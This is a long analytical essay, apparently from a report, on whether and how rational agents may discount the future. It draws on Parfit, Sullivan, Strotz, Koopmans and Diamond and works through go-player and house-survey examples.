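The comparison with other people also troubled Sidgwick, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit developed it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The theory that each person should pursue her own self-interest lets her favour herself over other people but not today over tomorrow. Parfit asked why her reasons should depend on who she is but not on when she is choosing. Defenders of the theory have to explain this difference, which two other views avoid. Fully impartial morality gives no special place to either the person or the time, while the present-aim theory,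 on which a person has most reason to do whatever best achieves her present aims, gives a special place to both.

The present-aim theory does not imply that people should care less about the future, because a present aim can concern a time decades away. Podgorski points out that, on this theory, someone who expects to develop a passion for underwater hockey but now finds it pointless need not care about winning those future games. But if one of his present aims is a pleasant life, he has reason to give full weight to his pleasures at seventy.

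### The argument from arbitrariness

Parfit thought that a set of aims could be consistent and still be irrational. He imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday, though he knows that pain feels the same on both days. Parfit thought this was one of the clearest cases of irrational concern, because the distinction between Tuesdays and other days is arbitrary.

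Many philosophers believe that what they call "near bias" is arbitrary in the same way. A near-biased person wants her pleasures sooner and her pains later for no reason except their timing. Podgorski sets out the argument against her roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences.
2. Whether an experience comes sooner or later is an arbitrary difference.
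3. A near-biased agent's preferences respond to it.
4. So near bias is irrational.

"Arbitrary" here means that the difference gives the agent no reason to prefer one thing to the other. A taste for chocolate over vanilla is not a counterexample to the first premise, because someone with that taste enjoys chocolate more, which is a reason to choose it. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays has no similar reason for his preference.

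Podgorski thinks fewer people can use this argument than seem to think they can. Hume's followers reject the first premise because they think basic preferences neither have nor need reasons. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson hold a milder view. They think people can have reasons for their desires, but that some grounds for a desire are neutral. They would allow a desire based on neutral grounds, much as an act is morally permissible when there are no moral reasons for or against it.

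One can also dispute the second premise. Podgorski describes Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays so much that he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday than with anaesthetic on Monday. According to one common theory of welfare, a person's life goes better when he gets what he wants. On this theory, waiting until Tuesday is in one way better for Garfield, which gives him a reason to prefer it. Podgorski admits that a preference that supplies its own justification seems suspect. But he thinks Garfield could start with an unjustified preference and later hold it because satisfying it is good for him.

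The argument should persuade someone who believes that rational desires must match what is valuable, and that what is valuable doesn't depend on desires. Others can keep their view and conclude that Garfield is strange but not irrational. Parfit, by contrast, was so sure that the man who ignores future Tuesdays is irrational that he counted this as evidence against any theory that doesn't imply it.

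Greene also defends the argument against Callender's objection that purely temporal preferences do not exist in real life, where people always age while they wait and know that they will die. If Callender is right, the argument counts only against imaginary agents. Greene replies that a bad reason is still bad when somebody also has a good one. He builds on an example from Lowry and Peterson, in which somebody prefers a cheap fish and chip shop because it is more likely to give him food poisoning. That reason makes no more sense if he also likes the low prices. Likewise, a person may take the earlier cookie partly because the later one might go stale and partly because the earlier one comes sooner, and the second reason can be criticized on its own.

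This seems right, and the question then becomes whether we can criticize people's preferences themselves or only how well they fit together. Greene, who thinks near bias is irrational, and Podgorski, who is pessimistic about most arguments on either side, roughly agree that the dispute depends on this question.

### Sullivan's defence of neutrality

The philosopher Meghan Sullivan defends temporal neutrality in her book *Time Biases* (2018). Besides the argument from arbitrariness, she gives another that Timmerman (2020) lays out step by step in *Review of Time Biases*. It starts from the premise that a rational agent always prefers that her life from now on go as well as possible. A near-biased agent fails to do this when she picks a smaller good now over a greater one later, because her life from now on would go better if she waited. For example, many people would put off a two-hour colonoscopy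 today even if it meant a three-hour one in eighteen months.

The first step is a strong claim. A rational person can care about things other than how well her life goes, such as making beautiful art, and may give up some of her own welfare for them. Podgorski asks why she could not also care about timing. Some philosophers reply that they are discussing only "prudential" rationality, which concerns a person's own interest. Podgorski answers that we could just as easily define "Monday-prudential" rationality, which concerns what happens to a person on Mondays, and nobody would feel bound by it. A defender of neutrality who wants to show that near-biased people are irrational overall has to explain why timing cannot be one of the things they care about, which brings back the argument from arbitrariness.

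Measuring whether a life is going well is also a problem. A neutral observer adds up pleasures regardless of when they occur, and by that measure the near-biased person does worse. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* raises the possibility that one should judge a biased person's welfare from her own position in time. In the study it reports, people were asked about their wellbeing, and there was no evidence that the near-biased had less. A neutralist could fairly object that people answer such questions from their present perspective, so the study does not measure what neutralists mean by a good life.

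In a review of Sullivan's *Time Biases* (2019), Campbell finds a tension between the book's two principles. In a case from Parfit, a patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the past few days. Either she had an agonizing ten-hour operation yesterday, or she will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow. On the first principle, she should want her life from now on to go as well as possible, so she should hope that she has already had the ten-hour operation. But Sullivan also thinks the difference between past and future is arbitrary, so the patient should hope for tomorrow's operation, which involves less pain. Campbell suggests changing the first principle to cover the patient's life as a whole. That removes the conflict, but someone who is glad when a pain is over has little reason to accept the new version.

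Most people would hope for the ten hours in the past. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that many philosophers consider this hope reasonable but reject near bias. *Against Time Bias* (2015) argues that this combination is untenable and that whoever rejects near bias should accept complete neutrality. But one could equally conclude that if the patient's hope is reasonable, position in time can sometimes matter, so the case against near bias needs more than the general principle that it never does. Defenders of the combination usually say that past and future differ in some deep way that next week and next year do not.

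### Reasons to favour the near future

One of the more recent defences of near bias is Dale Dorsey's, which Podgorski discusses in detail. Dorsey argues that, just as morality lets people favour their friends and family, reason may let a person favour the stages of her life to which she is most closely tied, and that for most people these are the nearer ones.

It is hard to find a reason for favouring one's nearer self that matches the reasons for favouring parents or friends. People often favour their parents out of gratitude, but next week's self has done nothing for me yet. They favour friends because of their shared history, but I share no more history with myself next week than with myself at seventy. Dorsey could answer that caring deeply about someone is enough to justify favouring them. Podgorski replies that if caring just means giving extra weight, anyone who gave extra weight to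 people with green eyes would be justified in doing so, and that if it means something more like love, the fact that people are near-biased doesn't show that they love their nearer selves more.

Other philosophers, including Parfit, appeal to psychological connectedness, meaning the memories, beliefs, intentions and values a person shares with her later self. They argue that the less she shares, the less self-interested reason she has to care about that later self. Jeff McMahan supports the idea with the case of a twenty-year-old who will die within five years unless he takes a cure. The cure would give him sixty good years, but it would wipe his memory and transform his character. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking it is rational.

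Podgorski thinks most people would take McMahan's cure, and offers a case in which discounting for connectedness looks much worse. Next week Jekyll must have a painful operation and must also take a pill that changes his memory and personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it under the pill's influence. On the connectedness view, Jekyll has some reason to choose the two hours because the man who suffers them will be less connected to him, which seems plainly wrong. Doubts about the cure may come instead from the patient's attachment to his present projects and loved ones. On the present-aim theory, that attachment would matter without any discounting of later pleasure.

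Jekyll recovers the next day, so he is more closely connected to himself in a month than to himself under the pill. Connectedness often weakens with time, but not always, and someone who cared less about their future because of weaker connectedness would not have a pure time preference. Yu (2025) partially defends near bias in *Time Biases and Rationality*.

### The charge of discrimination

Yudkowsky's essay *Against Discount Rates* is about other people's futures. He accepts that interest, lost opportunities and the risk of catastrophe can justify treating later benefits differently. But he thinks that caring 5% more about a poor family's clean water in 2008 than about a similar family's in 2009 is discrimination, much like racial discrimination. He calculates that, when compounded, this rate would justify letting 168 people be tortured in a century to save one person from torture today.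 He also applies the rate to the past and concludes that anyone who really holds it should be willing to burn more than 1.2 billion people today to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600.

In the forum exchange, the opponent thought Yudkowsky had put the issue almost correctly. The opponent saw the question as whether someone choosing in 2007 should care 5% more about helping the 2008 family than the 2009 one. Another commenter pointed out that this would be a fact about the decision maker, not about the families' relative worth.

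As Callender explains, people who discount usually measure the delay from the moment they choose, so they can discount the years ahead without giving extra value to 1600. The Bruno calculation doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that earlier dates are more valuable in themselves and that a life is therefore worth more the further back in history it was lived. The forum opponent added elsewhere that his decisions can't affect past events, so how he values them makes no difference to his choices.

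Saying that the lower weight someone gives to others is a fact about him, and not a claim about their worth, does not answer the charge of discrimination. An employer who turns away applicants because of their race could sincerely say the same, and he would still be discriminating. The complaint is that he treats people worse because of something that gives him no good reason to, whether he thinks the lower weight reflects their worth or only his own attitude.

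The opponent needs a reason why someone may favour people who live closer to her in time. Parents can spend more on their own child without thinking that other children matter less, so not every unequal weight is discrimination. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that nearness in time always strengthens certain moral duties, including the duty to save people, and acknowledges that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss this view. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, asks whether a pure time preference between generations can be justified. Partiality towards one's own children and grandchildren is perhaps the most promising basis for one. But a donor in 2007 has no closer tie to the 2008 family than to the 2009 family. Her partiality would have to depend on kinship, which is only loosely related to when people live.

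A defender of discounting might reply that everyone's interests eventually get full weight, since the 2009 family will be the near one for whoever is choosing in 2008. This helps only when the later decision maker can make up for the earlier neglect. Suppose a town buries waste that will leak in 200 years and that nobody will be able to dig up. If a death counts 5% less with each year of delay, preventing one death today outweighs preventing about 28,500 deaths from the leak. By the time those deaths are near enough to get full weight, nobody will be able to prevent them.

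The charge is moral, so a Humean can accept it and still deny that the discounter is irrational. But the forum opponent claimed that agents who are both rational and moral can discount for non-instrumental reasons, and he hasn't shown that discounting is moral when it affects other people.

### What this means for priority and derivation

If Hume is right, the priority claim holds in its strongest form wherever the choice depends on how much weight the agent gives the future. She needs that weight before she can rank her options, and she can't determine by reason what it should be. The non-derivation claim also holds, because learning about costs and probabilities helps her get what she wants but doesn't settle whether to want it.

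If Sidgwick, Rawls and Sullivan are right, an agent must still settle how much weight to give the future before deciding how to act, but only one weight is correct. The priority claim would still hold as a claim about logical order, but agents who gave the future different weights could not all be right. The non-derivation claim would be easier to defend, because no sound argument could lead to fundamental indifference.

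Nagel's view changes more of the claim that concern for the future must be settled first. On his account, a person who can recognize reasons at all already treats her later reasons as reasons now. She doesn't first have to acquire a separate concern for the future, though she may still have to settle how much those reasons count. On the present-aim theory, her present aims determine how much they count. If those aims are all about today, she is indifferent to the future, and a forecast that is easier to get will give her no reason to change.

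Connectedness is the hardest case for the non-derivation claim. Suppose a woman learns that a disease will destroy her memory and character in ten years, and concludes that she has no self-interested reason to care what happens to her afterwards. She has reasoned from a fact to indifference, but she could do so only because she already believed that connectedness determines how much her later life matters to her. Her reasoning was not instrumental, since the fact did not concern the drawbacks or likelihood of anything. These theories account for limited foresight mainly through Sidgwick's allowance for uncertainty.

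## Mathematical results on choices over an endless future

Even if reason allows people to care less about the future, consistency might restrict how they do it. Economists have studied this by proposing axioms, which are conditions that reasonable preferences might satisfy, and proving which ways of discounting satisfy them. Their best-known theorems require the same discount factor for every period of delay. They don't determine its size, although some exclude 0 and 1.

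### Keeping to a plan

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked under what conditions a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will continue to follow it, if nothing unexpected happens. His example is someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a number of years. The weight he gives a pleasure can depend on how far away it is or on its calendar date. Champagne on 26 September might matter more to him because that day is his birthday, in which case its weight stays the same whenever he thinks about it, or because it is soon, in which case its weight changes as the day approaches.

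Strotz proved that when weights are based on distance in time, a person is sure to keep to his plan only if a delay of t periods has the weight k^t, where k is a constant. Suppose k is 0.9 a year. In 1956, a util in 1957 has weight 0.9 and a util in 1958 has weight 0.81, so the later util counts nine-tenths as much as the earlier one. In 1957 the weights are 1 and 0.9, so the ratio is the same. With weights of any other form, the ratio between the weights of some dates changes as the dates approach. Such a change led the agent in Podgorski's example to pay two fees and end up where she started.

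The proof works equally well for a k of 0.5 or 0.99. Strotz also didn't claim that people ought to have weights of this form. He saw nothing "patently irrational" in someone whose plans conflict over time, as long as she takes the conflict into account. She can bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan among those she will actually follow.

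According to HET Website's *Varying Time Preference*, Ramsey argued in 1928 that a person who discounts must use one constant rate, and that the size of the rate matters a great deal. If two dynasties have different constant rates and can lend to each other, the thrifty one ends up in bliss and the other at subsistence level. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey later found that this need not happen if the utility of one period depends on what happens in others.

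Strotz's result doesn't apply to weights based on calendar dates. A commenter on the online essay *Rationalists don’t care about the future* similarly argued that the proof covers only agents whose weights depend on how far a year is from the present. For example, a woman could give full weight to every year up to 2060 and none to any year after it. She would never reverse a plan because of these weights, so consistency gives her no reason to start caring about 2061.

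The essay was about how little the far future matters under a constant discount rate. It considered a civilization that spreads through the galaxy at the speed of light, so that its utility grows roughly with the square of time, and halved the weight of a unit of utility every ten years. It concluded that everything after the first ten years makes up only 3.3% of the total, but 3.3% is actually the share from the first ten years. The conclusion that the far future matters little still holds over a longer span, since everything after the first two centuries makes up only about 0.01% of the total.

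### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered consumption programmes that go on forever. He proved that a few simple postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired some technical faults in his analysis, including an unintended limit on how large utility could be. In their version, anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks programmes by the sum

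u(x₁) + D·u(x₂) + D²·u(x₃) + …

where x₁ is what she consumes in the first period, x₂ in the second and so on, and the discount factor D lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The central axiom is stationarity. If two programmes have the same first period, dropping that period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which programme a person prefers. Suppose both programmes begin with a year in Rome, then one continues with Paris and then London, and the other with London and then Paris. If she prefers the first programme, she must also prefer Paris then London to London then Paris when the choice starts immediately.

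This excludes total indifference to the future. Someone who cares only about the first period ranks the two programmes equally, because both begin in Rome. By stationarity, she must then be indifferent between starting in Paris and starting in London. The same reasoning applies to any two programmes, so she could satisfy stationarity only by not caring about the first period either. Another axiom, sensitivity, requires her to care about it. But a person who gave no weight to the future would have no reason to accept stationarity, so the theorem doesn't show that she has made a mistake.

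A different axiom rules out a factor of 1. Under it, every programme is exactly as good as some programme that never changes. Take a programme that gives 1 util in the first year and nothing afterwards. With a factor of 0.95, it is as good as 0.05 utils every year forever, since 0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1. Without discounting, any positive yearly amount eventually adds up to more than 1 util, while a yearly amount of zero adds up to less. No constant programme is equally good, so a believer in temporal neutrality has to give up the axiom. This doesn't seem a serious loss, because it's hard to see why a reasonable person must consider every programme exactly as good as some constant one.

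These theorems start from a person's complete preferences between programmes and derive her discount factor from them. They are compatible with the priority claim, because anyone who can rank every programme has already settled how much she will give up sooner to gain something later. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that only one discount factor fits her preferences. A person who has not yet decided how much to care about her old age can't use the theorem to find out.

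### From neutrality to a constant rate

In 1982, Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein proved a similar theorem for simpler choices, each between one good at one date and another good at another date. Callender explains in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023) that four of their five axioms are the usual ones for a well-defined utility function and the fifth is stationarity.

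Preferences between single goods arriving at different times don't determine a unique discount factor. Someone with a yearly factor of 0.9 who chooses between 10 utils now and 11 next year is comparing 10 with 9.9. If we square the utilities and the discount factor, she is comparing 100 with 121 × 0.81, or about 98. Squaring never changes the order of positive numbers, so both descriptions fit all her choices between single goods. To say how much she discounts, we need a separate measure of how much the goods are worth to her when they arrive.

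Callender thinks stationarity has little appeal as a rule of reason. In a preprint of the same paper, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, he imagines somebody who never wants fish twice in a row. She may prefer fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables over the next three days, but reverse that preference if she eats fish today. These preferences violate stationarity but seem sensible.

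To give stationarity a better basis, he uses three conditions from the economist Yoram Halevy. They are easiest to see with the man who takes one cookie now over two tomorrow, but would wait for two cookies in eight days over one in seven:

- **Stationarity.** On any one day, he makes the same choice between one cookie and two a day later, however far away both are.
- **Consistency.** He makes the same choice between cookies on two fixed dates, whichever day he chooses on.
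- **Invariance.** He makes the same choice if the day of choosing and the dates of the cookies all move by the same amount.

Any two of these imply the third. The man already violates stationarity today, but he hasn't yet broken his plan. If he takes the single cookie when the week is up, he violates consistency. If he waits as planned, he violates invariance, because he is now patient in the same situation where he was impatient a week earlier.

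Callender then distinguishes two versions of temporal neutrality. On the "tensed" version, an event's distance from the present shouldn't matter, which he takes to imply consistency. On the "tenseless" version, its calendar date shouldn't matter, which implies invariance. Anyone who accepts both must therefore satisfy stationarity and, given the other axioms, discount at a constant rate.

Both conditions for neutrality about time permit discounting because they allow the gap between two rewards to matter. Any constant rate satisfies them, however steep, and Callender notes that a negative rate, which gives more weight to later utils, would too. To get a rate of zero, he adds a condition he calls Strict Temporal Neutrality, under which delivery dates make no difference. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would then have to prefer it even if the blue car came today and the red one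 in a hundred years. He suspects that anyone who requires this must give up the Humean view that people can criticize only combinations of preferences.

One can also reject the two weaker conditions. People's tastes change, and someone who expects to be dead in 2080 has a good reason to care about calendar dates. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2018) argues that it is often rational to discount at a non-constant rate. In *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, Webb (2026) represents changing tastes with a changing utility function and keeps the schedule of discount factors fixed. He proves which condition makes the fixed schedule appropriate and which further condition makes its rate constant. His results don't determine the discount factors themselves, which he describes as "idiosyncratic".

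### The go player's lessons

The opponent in the forum exchange gave an example in which the size of the discount factor matters. A go player in a coffee shop gains 1 util for each win, loses 1 for each defeat, and plans to play forever. If he plays slowly, he finishes one game an hour and wins 70% of them, which earns him 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 utils an hour. If he plays fast, he finishes three games an hour and wins 60%, which earns him 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 utils an hour, so he plays fast. He can also give up 50 utils and a week of play to take a week of go lessons, which would turn 1% of his losses into wins.

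The opponent did not solve the problem or say how many hours a week the man plays. The solutions below are this report's own calculations and assume he plays 40 hours a week.

In a normal week he plays 120 fast games, loses 48 of them and earns 24 utils. A week of lessons therefore costs him 50 + 24 = 74 utils. It turns about half a loss a week into a win, and since each such change is worth 2 utils, he gains 0.96 utils a week. Without discounting, he recovers the cost after about 77 weeks. With a weekly discount factor of D, the lessons are worth taking if

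0.96 × D / (1 − D) > 74

This requires a weekly factor above about 0.987, or a yearly factor above about 0.51. To decide about one week of lessons, he only needs to know whether his factor is above that threshold.

To decide how many weeks of lessons to take, he needs to know more. After n weeks of lessons, another week adds only 0.96 × 0.99^n utils a week. If he lives forever and doesn't discount, even a tiny weekly gain eventually adds up to more than he gives up for the extra week, which is at most 170 utils (the fee of 50 and up to 120 utils of lost play). No plan is best, because he can improve any plan that ends the lessons by adding a week, but if he never ends them he never plays and loses 50 utils a week forever.

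Koopmans met the same difficulty in a paper on economic growth in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. In one case he considered, delaying the reward for an early sacrifice always increases total utility, however long it has already been delayed. He also found no apparent way to give equal weight to everyone in a population that grows forever, and suggested that an endless future limits which ethical principles people can adopt.

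One discussant in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* extended the argument to show that it had gone wrong. If time has no end, negative discount rates leave nothing to maximize. If time also has no beginning, positive rates fail too in a stationary economy, leaving only zero. People would then have no choice about how much to discount, a conclusion he considered fallacious even though the mathematics was correct.

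The go player could adopt a discount factor just to avoid this problem, and the forum opponent called discounting the standard way to do so. Any yearly factor below 1, whether 0.5 or 0.999, gives him a best number of lessons, so he can't choose between factors just by needing a best plan, and he never has to be totally indifferent to the future. He could also use the factor only for calculation, without changing how much he cares about the future, and if he is mortal, he doesn't need it at all.

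### When the risk of death acts like discounting

Suppose the player has a 5% chance of dying each year and no pure time preference. After the current week, he can expect about 1,013 further weeks of play. Another week of lessons pays as long as

0.99^n × 0.96 × 1,013 > 170 − 96 × 0.99^n

The left side is the expected gain from the lessons, and the right side is the fee plus the play he misses, which is worth more as he improves. The inequality holds for every n up to 182, so he should take lessons for 183 weeks, or about three and a half years, after which he would win roughly 94% of his fast games. The lessons are worth starting even though he has about a one in six chance of dying before he finishes them.

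An immortal player with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 should also take 183 weeks, because a constant hazard rate of h per period has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − h. If an agent also has a pure discount factor D, the combined discount factor is D × (1 − h). This equivalence is usually credited to the economist Menahem Yaari's 1965 study of saving when people don't know how long they will live.

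If the go player also cares about his daughter's education after his death, his chance of dying gives him no reason to discount that.

The equivalence also fails when his choices change his yearly risk of death. Suppose a different route to the coffee shop would cut that risk from 5% to 4%. At 24 utils a week, his expected total from playing would rise from about 24,300 to about 30,600 utils, so he should accept any inconvenience that takes away less than about 6,200 utils. The immortal player with a factor of 0.95 takes the same number of lessons but would gain nothing from the safer route.

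The defender's test for instrumental discounting was whether an agent responds to changing risk. The forum opponent objected that this would show whether the agent is rational, not whether all her discounting is instrumental. The example of the go player shows that the opponent was right. If the yearly risk falls from 5% to 1%, a player without time preference should increase his lessons from 183 weeks to 338, and a player who also has a pure discount factor of 0.95 should increase them from 123 to 167. Both respond to the risk, so the response alone doesn't distinguish them. But the defender also suggested comparing an agent's discounting with the curve her risks predict. This works here if we know the risk, because only the first player takes the predicted number of lessons.

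The comparison is harder when the hazard rate is not constant or the agent doesn't know it. Suppose his yearly risk is either 1% or 9%, and he thinks both equally likely. He should discount the first year by 5%, but the twenty-first year by only about 2.3% relative to the twentieth, because if he is still alive by then, his risk is probably the low one. To an observer, he seems less impatient about more distant years. But he has no reason to go back on his plans, because they already account for the evidence that surviving twenty years would give him.

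*Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* shows that when the discount rate is not constant, a model in which people's preferences shift over time has a counterpart with consistent preferences that predicts the same behaviour. The paper suggests that what looks like declining impatience may be a simple way for the brain to combine constant discounting with the risk of death. If so, some of what economists observe is only behaviour that looks like discounting.

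### Effects that fade

The opponent also described a version of the example that he did not work out. About every six months, the player has a small stroke that turns 5% of his wins into losses. About once a year, he has a breakthrough that turns 10% of his losses into wins. The opponent guessed that this kind of uncertainty doesn't justify discounting, but that similar cases would.

Suppose one of two identical players takes a week of lessons, which raises his chance of winning a game from 60% to 60.4% and gives him a lead of 0.4 percentage points. A stroke multiplies each player's chance of winning by 0.95, which leaves 95% of the lead. A breakthrough multiplies each player's chance of losing by 0.9, which leaves 90% of the lead. After two strokes and one breakthrough, about 81% of the lead remains. If strokes come at random twice a year on average and breakthroughs once a year, the expected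 lead is about 82% of its original size after one year and about 14% after ten.

The lead is initially worth 0.96 utils a week, or about 50 a year. Because it shrinks at a continuous rate of 0.2 a year, its expected total value is about 50 / 0.2 = 250 utils, even though the player lives forever and doesn't discount. That is well above the 74 utils he gives up to take the lessons. If he also has a 5% yearly chance of dying, the value falls to about 200.

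An immortal player without strokes or breakthroughs, but with a yearly discount factor of 0.82, would also value the lessons at about 250 utils. A prize worth 100 utils in ten years, which neither strokes nor breakthroughs can affect, would distinguish the two. The player with the fading lead would value it at 100 utils, and the one who discounts at about 14. The player with the fading lead gives the future its full weight, but knows that this week's lessons will make little difference to how he plays in ten years.

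The opponent's guess was therefore right about values. For calculations about go lessons alone, though, the player could use a discount factor of 0.82 as a shortcut and get the right answer. He would go wrong only if he treated that factor as one of his basic values and then turned down the prize. Many ordinary decisions are probably like this. A person may ignore how today's small choices affect her life in thirty years because the effects will mostly have disappeared by then, not because she doesn't care about that part of her life. Noisy forecasts are different because an effect may last for decades even when nobody can predict it.

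### Rankings without a discount factor

An immortal agent who does not discount future utility can't compare choices by adding up the utility from each, because most of the totals are infinite. Mathematicians and economists have proposed several other ways to compare endless streams of utility.

Under the overtaking rule, one stream is better than another if its running total is higher from some date onwards. The stream with one week of lessons overtakes the stream with none after about 78 weeks, counting the week of lessons itself. The rule can't compare every pair of streams. If one stream's lead alternates between +1 and −1 forever, neither stays ahead for good. The go player still has no best plan under this rule, because he can improve any plan with a fixed number of lessons by adding one, and any plan that spreads lessons out forever by moving one of them earlier.

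The long-run average rule compares plans by their average utils per week over an endless future. It does give the player a best plan. He can take lessons in weeks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so that he never stops improving but the share of his time spent on lessons shrinks toward zero. His average then approaches 120 utils a week, the most he could ever earn. But he would need more than five billion billion years to halve his losses. Under this rule the delay doesn't matter, because no finite stretch of time affects the long-run average.

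The American mathematician David Blackwell considered plans that are best for every discount factor close enough to 1. If the player can take only one week of lessons or none, taking the week is best in this sense, because it is better for every yearly factor above about 0.51. If he can take as many weeks as he likes, the best number rises from 183 at a factor of 0.95 to 338 at 0.99, and keeps rising without limit as the factor approaches 1, so he again has no best plan. Blackwell's rule isn't quite neutral about time either, because it ranks a util this year above a util next year, as every factor below 1 does.

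| Rule | 1 util this year or 1 next year | 1 extra util once, or nothing | How many weeks of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly discount factor of 0.95 | This year | The extra util | 183 |
| Overtaking | Equally good | The extra util | No best plan |
| Long-run average | Equally good | Equally good | Lessons forever, at ever longer intervals |
| Blackwell's rule | This year | The extra util | No best plan |

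In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond published a proof that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. He considered streams that give a level of utility to each of an endless series of generations, and three conditions for ranking all such streams:

- Swapping the utilities of two generations leaves a stream equally good.
- Raising one generation's utility without lowering anyone else's makes a stream better.
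- The ranking has no jumps. If a series of streams, each exactly as good as A, gets closer and closer to B for all generations at once, then B is exactly as good as A.

No ranking satisfies all three. Suppose the first generation has 0 utils, and every fraction from 0 to 1, inclusive, is the level of some later generation. Take ten later generations with 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now suppose the first generation gets 1 util instead, the generation that had 1 gets 0.9, and so on down to the generation that had 0.1, which gets 0. The new stream has the same levels as the old one in a different order, so by the first condition the two are exactly as good as each other. The first generation has gained 1 util, and ten others have each lost 0.1.

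With a thousand generations in the line, each loses only a thousandth of a util. As the line gets longer, each loss shrinks towards zero, and the streams approach one in which the first generation has gained a util and nobody has lost anything. The third condition implies that this stream is exactly as good as the original, but the second implies that it is better.

Each way of ranking streams violates at least one of the conditions. Discounting violates equal treatment because a util counts for less when it goes to a later generation. The overtaking rule treats generations equally but allows jumps. The long-run average rule treats generations equally and has no jumps, but a gain or loss to one generation doesn't affect its ranking.

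Choosing between these rules therefore involves deciding how much the future should count. Someone who adopts the long-run average has decided that the next thousand years, taken alone, don't matter at all. Adopting overtaking means deciding that they do, and accepting that there is sometimes no best plan. Temporal neutrality can't settle the choice, because both rules are neutral between any two dates. Working out which rule best serves one's aims can't settle it either, because serving them over an endless future means something different under each rule.

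An agent with a fixed last date avoids the problem because she can add up her utility at each date, giving every date the same weight, but somebody has to choose the last date. Strotz mostly assumed a finite period for convenience, and remarked that this only meant supposing that a person has "idle curiosity" about what happens after several millennia.

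## Models in which prediction is costly or unreliable

The go player knew what a week of lessons would do for his game. People usually know much less about the later effects of a choice. The machinist's decision whether to look into the noise followed a simple rule for when to find out:

predict if w × G > c

Here w is the weight the agent gives to later outcomes, G is the expected gain from knowing, measured in utils when the gain arrives, and c is what she gives up now to make the prediction.

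Ada, Ben and Cora are each about to buy a house that may subside in twenty years. A survey has a one in four chance of finding a fault. A buyer who learns of a fault can take an equally good house next door and avoid 40 utils of trouble, so the expected gain from the survey is 10 utils. The survey would cost Ada and Ben 2 utils each. Ada gives the future full weight, so she orders it. Ben gives the future a weight of 0.1, so the survey is worth only 1 util to him and he doesn't order it. Cora gives the future full weight, but she doesn't order the survey either, because her house stands on a steep slope and the survey would cost her 12 utils.

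Ben and Cora both buy their houses knowing nothing about subsidence, Ben because he cares too little about the future and Cora because the survey costs too much. Even someone who cares fully and can get a cheap forecast may have no reason to predict. For example, if no other house is for sale and nobody can repair the fault, the survey cannot change what the buyer does, so G is zero.

Adriani and Sonderegger (2019), in *Optimal similarity judgments in intertemporal choice (and beyond)*, use a similar cost-benefit analysis to work out when people should bother to distinguish between two time periods. For example, someone choosing between deliveries in 24 and 25 months may sensibly treat the dates as the same, because the difference isn't worth thinking about.

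A problem with the rule is that an agent needs some idea of G before she makes the prediction. Cora has to know that about one house in four has a fault. If that figure also took effort to find, she would first have to decide whether it was worth finding, and so on. At some point she has to rely on a guess or a habit, and if she guesses too low, she will neglect outcomes she would have wanted to look into.

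### Supplying the forecast free

A free forecast, like the doctor's for the machinist, tests whether someone cares about the future. Suppose Ben and Cora each receive a free report of a fault in their house, and the house next door is 1 util less pleasant now. Cora takes the house next door to avoid 40 utils of later trouble. Ben gives the future a weight of 0.1, so avoiding that trouble is worth 4 utils to him, and he takes it too. Dan receives the same report but keeps his house because he gives the future no weight.

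The test distinguishes Dan from the others, but it distinguishes Ben from Cora only when acting requires a larger sacrifice. If taking the house next door means giving up 10 more utils, Cora still takes it but Ben does not.

The result is only as reliable as the conditions of the test. Cora might ignore the report because she suspects the surveyor of drumming up business. Dan might act on it because thinking about cracks would spoil his evening. The forecaster's own attitude to time can also matter. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) works out the best forecast for a forecaster who discounts the future, and finds that discounting makes events look more likely to happen soon. If an event is equally likely at any moment in the next ten years, an honest forecaster gives it a 50% chance of happening within five. Under the paper's formula, a forecaster who discounts at 20% a year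 would report about 73%. As the discount rate grows without limit, the best forecast puts the event at the earliest possible date.

Someone who cares about a future she can't foresee will also tend to save and keep her options open. Suppose Cora could put aside money that would bring her 5 utils if she spent it today. If the house has a fault, the money will prevent 30 of the 40 utils of trouble, and if not, she can spend it later for 4 utils. The expected benefit of saving is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 4 = 10.5 utils, which is more than 5, so Cora saves, though Dan doesn't.

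This evidence is weaker than a response to a free forecast. Ben cares a little about the future but doesn't save either, because 10.5 future utils are worth only about 1 to him. People also sometimes save only for their present peace of mind. But poor foresight alone can't easily explain why a person never saves, never insures and never pays to keep a choice open.

### Rougher forecasts and later ones

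Cora could also do what the forum opponent recommended and use a less accurate method, such as asking the neighbours whether their walls have cracked. Suppose asking reduces her utility by 1 util and catches six in ten faults, with no false alarms. The expected benefit is 6 utils, so her net expected gain is 5. Ben doesn't ask, because 6 utils later are worth only 0.6 to him now.

Rough forecasts are easy to get for many things, which helps the opponent's side. If the best forecast would take too much time or money, a person who cares fully about the future will often settle for a worse one. She will neglect the matter completely only if every useful forecast would take more time or money than it is worth to her.

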